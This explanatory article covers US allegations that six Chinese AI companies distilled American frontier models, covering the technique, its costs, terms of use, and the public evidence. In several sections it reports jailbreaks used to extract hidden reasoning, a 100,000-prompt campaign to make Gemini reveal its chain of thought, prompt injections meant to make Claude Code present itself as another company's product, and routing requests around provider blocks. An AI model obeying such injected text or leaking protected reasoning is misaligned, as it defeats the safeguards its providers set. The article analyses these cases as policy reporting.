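# The US accusation that Chinese AI companies distilled American models, and the threat of sanctions

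## What is distillation, and when is it ordinary practice?

The United States and China are in dispute over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber defense agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and against the makers' terms of use, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions over the practice in July, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

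Part of the American concern is about chips. The US restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and a company that distills a rival's model may be able to build a better model with the chips it has. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Chinese use of distillation was broadening and could undercut those restrictions.

### The companies and their models

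All six accused companies train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants:

- DeepSeek makes the V3 and R1 models, and became known worldwide when it released R1 in early 2025.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models, of which K3 came out in July 2026.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes a model named M2.
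- StepFun, also in Shanghai, makes the Step models.
- Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

Among the American companies, Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes the GPT models that run ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. These are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable of their time.

### The classic method

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until its probabilities fit a set of examples. These examples usually come from people, but in distillation they come from another model, called the teacher. The model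 being trained is called the student.

Distillation is older than chatbots. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks makes almost any system more accurate, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. Three Google researchers, building on work by Rich Caruana and others, proposed training one small network to imitate the whole group in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). They had noticed that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a network that sorts photographs may assign a tiny probability to a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it assigns to the BMW being a carrot.

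Engineers therefore fit the student to two targets at once. Write t(k) for the probability that the teacher gives to option k, s(k) for the student's probability, and y for the correct label. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) in this form:

Loss = −log s(y) + λ · Σₖ t(k) · log [ t(k) / s(k) ]

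The first term is large when the student puts little probability on the correct label. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's whole distribution is from the teacher's and is zero only when the two match. λ sets how much weight the teacher's distribution gets.

Fang and colleagues use the example of a cat picture, for which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. Suppose a student also gives 0.72 to cat but swaps the probabilities for fox and rabbit. Its first term is 0.33, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, but its second term is 0.41, where a perfect copy would have zero. The student's mistake can be detected only by comparing its output with the teacher's probabilities, because the label covers only the correct answer.

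A very confident teacher is hard to learn from because the informative probabilities are close to zero. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 with a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. They solve this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 in that example change from 1, 0.000001 and 0.000000001 to roughly 1, 0.5 and 0.35, which a student can learn from.

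On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for this training. After they corrected a single bias parameter, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

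### Distilling from text alone

The classic method needs the teacher's probabilities. A company can get these from its own models, and anyone can get them from an open-weight model, whose maker has published the weights for others to download and run. Most of the leading American models are closed. Customers use them through an app or an API, and receive essentially text. An API is a paid interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers.

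An outsider therefore trains on the text. The steps are simple: write a large number of prompts, send them to the teacher, store the answers, throw out the bad ones, and then adjust the student until it gives the remaining answers as high a probability as possible. For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

Loss = −Σᵢ log s(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The training loss has one term per token, and the term is large wherever the student gave a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. Developers use the same procedure to train a model on human-written answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that it transfers behavior through text without access to the teacher's probabilities. The teacher and student also don't need to share a vocabulary of tokens.

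The two methods are mathematically similar. If an outsider drew very many answers to the same prompt, the average of this loss would approach the divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that training cannot change. With one answer per prompt, the estimate is rough. A single reply to the cat picture is probably "cat", and an outsider would need roughly a hundred replies to learn, within a few percentage points, that the teacher gives "fox" a 20% probability. Text carries less information per example than probabilities do, so an outsider needs more examples, which is presumably one reason the disputed campaigns ran to millions of requests.

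Another weakness of training on finished answers is that the student, in use, continues from its own text, so one wrong step puts it in a situation the teacher's answers didn't cover. Song and Zheng, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, cite a result from imitation learning showing that, in the worst case, a small error rate ε produces a total error that grows as εT² over T steps, so doubling the number of steps quadruples it. Their survey is about the usual remedy, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher gives guidance on it. A closed teacher can give this guidance only as text or grades, and the student's developers have to keep requesting more.

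### What the different outputs teach

A plain answer gives the student one example of what to write. This is enough to pass on format, tone and a good deal of factual content. It can also mislead the people doing the training, because a student can imitate the teacher's style without matching its competence. Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which this happened.

A student model can learn more if its training data include the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The loss then covers both the reasoning and the answer, so the student practices each intermediate step. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, considers these chains the most valuable target for Chinese developers, because reasoning is among the most expensive capabilities to build. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation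 for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers on the subject. Providers often hide the chain or show only a summary, so outsiders have to draw it out with special prompts or reconstruct it. Even a genuine chain is imperfect training data. Fang and colleagues describe such traces as noisy, wordy and sometimes idiosyncratic, and newer methods compare several chains for the same problem or give extra weight to the steps that matter most.

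Records of tool use have become valuable as models have started to work as agents, which run programs, search files and edit code by themselves. A record contains each command the model issued and the result that came back, in order, through to the end of the task. A student model trained on these records gets examples of when to use a tool and what to do after an error message, which a final answer does not contain. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

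A teacher model can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student makes several attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A strong model can do the scoring against a written list of criteria, so that its grades are the reward signal. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way. A grade by itself conveys little information, because it applies to only one attempt and does not show a better one. But it is specific to the student's own mistakes, and the student never copies the teacher's text.

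This is hardly distillation in the 2015 sense. The legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj notes that the word once meant training on a teacher model's probabilities and now also covers training on pairs of prompts and answers, on reasoning traces, and on the verdicts of a model used as a judge. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) accepts the broader use, as do the US agencies in practice. A count of "distillation" requests can therefore mix quite different activities, some of which are hard to distinguish from a customer checking its own product.

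### What the text costs

Anthropic's February count was over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, and all tokens cost $15 per million, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000.

Both assumptions are rough. Providers charge less for the tokens a customer sends than for the tokens the model writes, which lowers the bill. Agent sessions can be far longer than 2,000 tokens, which raises it. If the average were 20,000 tokens, the bill would be $4.8 million. Gray-market resellers also offer access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

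The $480,000 is about 9% of the best-known published training cost, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3, but the ratio means little. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, leaving out salaries and the research and trial runs that came before it. The $480,000 buys only text, and a developer still needs a capable student model and has to filter the text and pay for the computing power to train on it. The $480,000 also reflects Anthropic's count for three companies, and DeepSeek's share of that count was about 1%.

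The agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the example suggests that the correction could be modest, at least at list prices and for volumes like those Anthropic reported. They could also mean what American companies spent developing the abilities behind the data, which is a much larger sum, but DeepSeek never paid it. This second reading is closer to Anthropic's complaint that competitors can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, that independent development would take.

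### Permitted distillation

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. The three agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". Most commonly, a company distills its own models. It trains one large, expensive model and uses it to teach smaller ones that it can sell cheaply. Anthropic describes this as routine among frontier labs.

Scientists with small budgets also distill models. Fang and colleagues distilled two models that predict where in a cell a protein resides. These teachers had 650 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The student had 8 million, up to 150 times fewer, and reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.81 and 0.80 for the teachers. A loss of five or six points is often acceptable if an ordinary laboratory can then run the model.

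Anyone can distill an open-weight model. DeepSeek used R1 to train a series of much smaller models, and its license for R1 lets others do the same. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training on chains of thought from frontier models as routine in research on small open models. One of the models that the US agencies say Moonshot distilled is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive license. Training on its output does not by itself break any of OpenAI's rules.

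It is harder to establish how often American companies distill one another's models without permission. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". His admission about xAI is good evidence because it ran against his interest, but the generalization is weaker because it excused him. Sokhansanj, who recounts the testimony, also quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, as calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

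### What the terms of use forbid

The difference between the permitted cases and the disputed ones is mostly contractual. Anthropic's *commercial terms* forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's agreement for business and API customers forbids them to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. OpenAI's *business terms* also prohibit "model extraction or stealing attacks", and its *Europe Terms of Use* forbid any automatic extraction of output. Google has a comparable clause for Gemini, according to a Chinese legal scholar whose work Cheung summarizes.

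Much depends on the word "compete". An insurer that uses GPT's answers to train a small model for sorting its mail presumably does not compete with OpenAI. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot plainly does, and all six accused companies offer general-purpose models. Customers can also get permission. OpenAI's ban applies "except for a Permitted Exception", and Anthropic's, as worded in its *k12 terms* for schools, applies "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". The grammar of Anthropic's clause leaves some doubt about whether the exception covers training models or only reselling the service.

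Chinese companies face a more basic obstacle, because Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A Chinese developer who signs up through a reseller therefore breaks the rules just by signing up, whatever the purpose. Whether breaching such terms is also illegal is a separate question. The US government calls distilling a company's model without the company's permission "adversarial distillation". Cheung uses the term more narrowly, for large-scale campaigns that breach the terms of use and aim at uses that the original model's safeguards would block. Cheung looks for signs such as attempts to hide where a student model's training data came from.

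## What exactly has the US government alleged?

Since January 2025, American officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling US models, and the accusations have become more specific. An adviser to President Trump made the first accusation, against a single company, in a television interview. By September 2026, three agencies had accused six companies in writing and listed the American models each had allegedly distilled.

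### The accusations before September 2026

DeepSeek released R1 in the third week of January 2025. On 28 January, a Fox News interviewer asked David Sacks, whom Trump had just appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, whether intellectual property theft might explain the company's progress. "It's possible," Sacks replied, according to *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models*. He said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". Firstpost's *Did DeepSeek use OpenAI's models to train its own?* (2025) covered the interview the next day.

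Sacks did not describe the evidence. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that OpenAI also declined to describe it. The company said only that China-based companies and others were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were reportedly still investigating. Neither Sacks nor anyone else in the government mentioned a government inquiry, so he seems to have relied on what OpenAI believed.

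The White House put the charge in writing on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, sent a memo on "adversarial distillation" to the heads of executive departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records the memo's number as NSTM-4. In February, OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a letter to US lawmakers, and Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation.

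Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He attributed the campaigns to "foreign entities, principally based in China", a phrase that both Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) quote. He said these entities used proxy accounts to avoid detection, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its maker has tried to block. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios added that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that it can remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That phrase echoes a July 2025 executive order on the AI that federal agencies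 buy.

The memo named no company. Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, asked the White House for more detail about the threat and got no reply.

Kratsios also argued that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the models they produce. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, because a model that works poorly is not much of a threat. A day later, the State Department took the position that distilled models do well on published tests and worse elsewhere, which would make the two claims compatible.

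The State Department sent its message in a cable, dated Friday 24 April 2026, to American diplomatic and consular posts around the world. Reuters saw the cable, and Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026) carries the Reuters report. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It described products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". Kratsios had written that distillation can remove guardrails, but the department went further and alleged that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

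Kratsios wrote the memo to tell American agencies about a threat to American companies. The State Department sent the cable so that its diplomats would warn foreign governments about the risks of using distilled models and "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up". The warning was, in effect, also an argument against adopting Chinese AI. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on the day the cable went out. The department sent a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic message, for American diplomats to raise with Beijing.

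Anthropic had named the same three companies in February. The government may have taken the names from Anthropic or identified them through its own intelligence, and nothing public about the cable shows which. Just Security, writing after the two April documents, described the debate up to then as based on disclosures by the companies whose models had been distilled. DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge, saying that V3 used naturally occurring data from web crawling and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI.

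In early June, a presidential memorandum told agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centers that run them, against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In July, the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to build the newly released Kimi K3. Bessent threatened sanctions the same month.

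The July charge against Moonshot was much easier to prove or disprove than the earlier ones, because it is true only if Moonshot trained K3 on text from Fable. Sacks had said that DeepSeek learned from "OpenAI's models", and Kratsios had written in April about unnamed entities. Almost any confirmed case of distillation would have supported either statement.

### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September 2026. WaterISAC, a group that passes security warnings to water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A in its notice *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

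Agencies use cybersecurity advisories to warn organizations about a threat and explain how to defend against it. Most are about hackers or software flaws. An advisory does not charge anyone with a crime or impose a penalty, and the agencies don't have to prove its claims in court. The September advisory is marked for unrestricted sharing, so it contains only what the agencies were willing to make public, and they may know more.

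Their main allegation is that the six companies "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok "since at least late 2024". They say this broke the American companies' terms of use and reduced the time and money the Chinese companies needed to develop their models. They describe the result as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership".

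The figures are imprecise. Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges works out to roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, the length of a fairly long answer, but the average could be as low as 220 (2 billion tokens over 9 million exchanges) or as high as 4,500 (9 billion over 2 million). The totals may also be well above single-digit billions and millions. Anthropic alone had counted over 16 million exchanges with three of the companies by February, and the agencies attribute "billions of tokens" to Z.AI by itself.

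The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They cite the "sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" as evidence.

The agencies infer from the volume of requests that the company depended on the data, but the volume shows only that it wanted the data. Judging whether the data was the core of a model's development would also require knowing what else went into the model, and how much worse it would have been without the American text. A company might send millions of requests simply because they are cheap. Just Security's article, which argues for penalties against the Chinese labs, conceded in the spring that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The agencies may have answered that question with intelligence they cannot publish, but the reason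 they give in the advisory does not answer it.

The claim also differs in emphasis from what Kratsios wrote in April. He stressed that distilled models were fragile and might not hold up as American companies improved their defenses, while the agencies stress how much the Chinese companies gain. Both could be right, since a company can depend heavily on a method that produces unreliable models. But the two accounts have different implications for how much an American company should spend on defenses.

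### The six companies

The agencies give each company its own period and its own list of American models:

| Company | Period | American models | Chinese models said to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano", GPT-5; previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; Grok 4 | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 (two versions), Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
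| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 (standard and Codex), GPT-5 (Pro and Mini) | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Its own reasoning models |

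Claude appears in all six rows and GPT in five. Gemini appears in three, and Grok only in the rows for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lists don't show how many times a company queried each model, so a few thousand queries look the same as millions.

**DeepSeek.** The agencies say DeepSeek ran an organized campaign to produce synthetic training data, and targeted particular fields of knowledge to save on computing and research. Some of the capabilities they list concern reasoning and agents, such as "writing using CoT drafts" (CoT means chain of thought) and "agentic functions". Others are ordinary product features, including legal work, answering questions, coaching, and creative and professional writing. A few, such as "functional creation optimization", are too vague for an outsider to tell what DeepSeek wanted.

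The dates in this part of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled the twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly "GPT-4 Mini" existed by then. (OpenAI has sold no model under exactly that name, and the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.) Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the rest came later. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, which seems too late to count as mid-2025.

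The most likely explanation is that the agencies use "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and could have trained the later versions on text from Claude or Gemini. The end date would still be wrong, or at least carelessly stated.

The distinction matters because the original V3 and R1 made DeepSeek famous, and the disputed cost figure is for the original V3. The only models on the agencies' list that DeepSeek could have distilled to train those two are OpenAI's, so on this point the advisory adds little to what Sacks had said in January 2025. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model when R1 appeared. Nolan had suggested at the time that DeepSeek might have trained R1 on questions and answers from o1.

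**Moonshot AI.** Moonshot has the longest list, with eighteen entries. The agencies say it targeted software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, which is the training on example prompts and answers that usually follows a model's initial training. They also link specific American models to specific Moonshot models, alleging that the company extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3 and used data from GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. The K3 allegation repeats the science office's July charge, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI now support. The agencies do not say how much data counts as "significant".

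Some entries on the list look odd. Nano Banana is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which is also on the list, so the agencies seem to have counted one model twice. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was long obsolete when the alleged campaign began in mid-2025. Moonshot may have used old GPT-3 output, or the agencies may have used the name loosely. These oddities don't weaken the specific charge about Fable and K3, but they do suggest that the agencies compiled the list from raw records, such as model names in logs or datasets, without checking each entry against the makers' catalogs.

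**Alibaba.** The agencies allege that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering, customer service dialogue, and creation of images and characters. They also list "integration of RL, SFT, and distillation capabilities", an ambiguous phrase that presumably means Alibaba wanted help combining several training methods. The agencies identify the Claude models broadly, as "Claude-4", which is a generation of models, and as Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, which are product lines that include members of that generation. Anthropic had already publicly accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude, according to The Next Web, but the agencies describe Alibaba's conduct in much less detail than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

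**MiniMax.** The agencies say that in late 2025 MiniMax distilled chain-of-thought reasoning, software engineering and other capabilities from Claude and Gemini to improve M2. They also say its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to write, analyze and refine the company's own software. Developers all over the world use Claude Code this way. This is not in itself distillation, because getting help with code does not train a model on the answers. It could still break Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

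The agencies add that MiniMax used prompt injections, meaning text written to override a model's instructions, to try to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. They do not explain why. MiniMax may have wanted training data in which the assistant introduced itself as MiniMax's, because a model trained on Claude's answers can end up calling itself Claude. The company might also have wanted to offer Claude Code to users under its own name.

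SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies take this as a sign that MiniMax was watching Anthropic closely and had its systems ready. This is modest evidence at best, since switching to a newer model often takes little more than changing a name in the settings.

M2 raises the same question about dates as DeepSeek's models. MiniMax released it in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of the alleged teachers, in November. But it is easier to accept here that the name includes later versions, because the agencies write that MiniMax wanted to "improve" M2, and the company has kept releasing new versions, such as the M2.7 that CNAS mentions.

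The agencies say **StepFun** distilled nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic functions of Step 4. This is the most straightforward of the longer entries because all nine models existed during that period, the agencies name only one student model, and the listed models were known for those capabilities.

**Z.AI.** The most recent charge is against Z.AI. The agencies say that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CyberInsider reports the same volume and models, and SecureWorld adds that the aim was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. Press accounts of the advisory give a token count only for Z.AI. If the count covers only these two models, it means Z.AI concentrated heavily on two of the newest American systems, while DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly spread their requests over a dozen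 or more.

The focus of the allegations changed over time. DeepSeek's list includes a good deal of writing and question answering, but from mid-2025 on, the charges mostly concern software engineering and agents, which American companies were also concentrating on. This shift would be expected if the Chinese companies were choosing their targets deliberately, as the agencies allege, but equally if they were ordinary customers who wanted the best coding tools. It therefore can't show on its own whether they were distilling the models or just using them.

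### How the companies allegedly got access

The advisory accuses the companies of getting answers from American models through accounts and intermediaries. It does not accuse them of breaking into servers or copying a model's weights. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says the government accused the companies of distilling "illegally". The agencies' own terms are "malicious" and "unauthorized access", and the rules they say the companies broke are the providers' terms of use.

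According to the agencies, the Chinese companies sent requests by several routes: directly to the American companies' APIs, through cloud providers that offer the same models, through aggregators, and through the gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Aggregators give customers access to many companies' models through one connection, and some remove information about who is making the request. The agencies say that when a provider blocked one route, the Chinese companies' systems automatically moved the requests to another.

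The agencies also allege irregularities in the accounts, including false registrations and groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. They accuse the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, so they can be far cheaper for heavy users than paying per token. The agencies accuse StepFun in particular of pooling its employees' accounts. The companies also allegedly used jailbreaks to obtain reasoning that the providers hide. According to SecureWorld, the agencies name DeepSeek in particular as having done so.

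Some of these methods are stronger evidence of distillation than others. A programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude for ordinary work also needs a reseller, and people commonly share subscriptions to save money. Drawing out hidden reasoning is stronger evidence, because a developer training a model has much more use for the full chain of thought than a customer who only wants an answer. High request volume can also be strong evidence. The agencies report anywhere from thousands to millions of requests on a single topic, which they describe as "far exceeding legitimate use". It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for millions of requests other than large-scale testing, but thousands could have many innocent explanations.

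The agencies classify this conduct using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems, and SecureWorld reports that they added four techniques the catalog did not yet contain. SecureWorld interprets this as a sign that the agencies want distillation treated as adversary activity rather than a business dispute. Their recommendations to American companies, which include giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers, reflect the same view.

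### What the agencies attribute to the Chinese state

All of the charges so far concern companies, and the agencies say much less about the Chinese government. In their summary, they write that the six companies extracted the data "likely with Chinese government awareness". Later, they write that China's AI sector turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy" and did so "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government".

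The summary describes what six companies did, while the later sentence describes the whole sector, and its word "strategy" suggests a common plan. The agencies do not say that the Chinese government drew up such a plan, and the six competitors could each have decided to distill American models because it was cheap and worked.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for analysis in American intelligence reports, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%. If the agencies were following that standard, they think Beijing probably knew but see a 20 to 45% chance that it did not.

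"Awareness" is also a weak claim. A government can be aware of an operation that it ordered, approved or tolerated, or that an official only read about in the newspaper. When the NSA, CISA and the FBI believe a government is behind an operation, they usually say so. In February 2024 they called the Volt Typhoon hackers, who had broken into American infrastructure, "state-sponsored" by the People's Republic of China in the title of an advisory. They made no such claim about the distillation campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer that the government was aware, and present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything. The Next Web makes the same point, and finds the caution notable in a document so specific about technique.

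The agencies use the same phrase for all of this activity, but it is a stronger claim for some dates than for others. By 24 April 2026 the Chinese government certainly knew of the accusation, because the State Department had prepared a formal message for Beijing and the Chinese embassy in Washington was already calling the charges groundless. For Z.AI's activity up to mid-2026, or Moonshot's alleged use of Fable, it would be surprising if nobody in the government had at least asked. Knowing of an accusation is different from knowing that it is true, but a government that can question its own companies could find out fairly easily. The claim is much stronger for DeepSeek's activity in late 2024, because no American official had yet complained in public and Beijing would have had to learn of the campaign from DeepSeek or through its own monitoring.

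Some accounts have not clearly distinguished the companies from the Chinese state. In April, Axios wrote that the administration had accused "China-backed actors", but Kratsios's phrase "principally based in China" describes only where the entities are. Just Security's article argues that capabilities taken from American models could reach the Chinese military through Beijing's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. If that is right, the government could benefit from distillation without having ordered it or known about it at the time.

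## What evidence is public, and how strong is it?

The accusation that a Chinese company distilled Claude into its own model involves three claims: that someone misused accounts, that this company was behind them, and that it trained a particular released model on the answers. Each claim needs different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A provider like Anthropic can see misuse in its own records and can sometimes trace an account to the person using it, but it cannot see what anyone does with the answers.

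Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The rest comes from Chinese research papers, tests on the Chinese models, and statements by American officials.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sent its memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and Deccan Chronicle carried its report as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. OpenAI said it had detected networks of unauthorized resellers and "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses. It traced most distillation to China and some to Russia.

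The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes two more specific statements from OpenAI. OpenAI said it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". The second claim is more serious, because an engineer might use a router just to get help with ordinary work. But OpenAI can't normally see code that runs on someone else's computer. It could infer from the timing and format of requests that a program was sending them, but it would also have to infer the program's purpose, unless it had another source.

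Bloomberg's report does not include the number of accounts or requests. OpenAI said DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor. That model had not been released yet, so nobody could test it for signs of distillation.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its hidden chain of thought in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the wide variety of tasks that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, so the case is evidence of an attempt but not of success.

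Google attributed such attempts to researchers and private companies around the world, and named no company or country. In the same report it named hacking groups from China, Iran and North Korea, so it was willing to accuse Chinese actors when it thought it could identify them. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators in April that Chinese AI firms had carried out the attacks that all three American companies detected. She cites Google's report for this in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), but the report does not support it. The September advisory does accuse three Chinese companies of distilling Gemini, so the agencies must have had evidence that Google did not publish in February.

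### Anthropic's numbers

Anthropic has published much more detail. On 23 February it reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed a share of them to each of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a letter dated 10 June to two members of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts. Freifeld (2026) reported on the letter two weeks later in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

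| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Main targets | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censorship | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
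| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing of its product plans |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Not reported |

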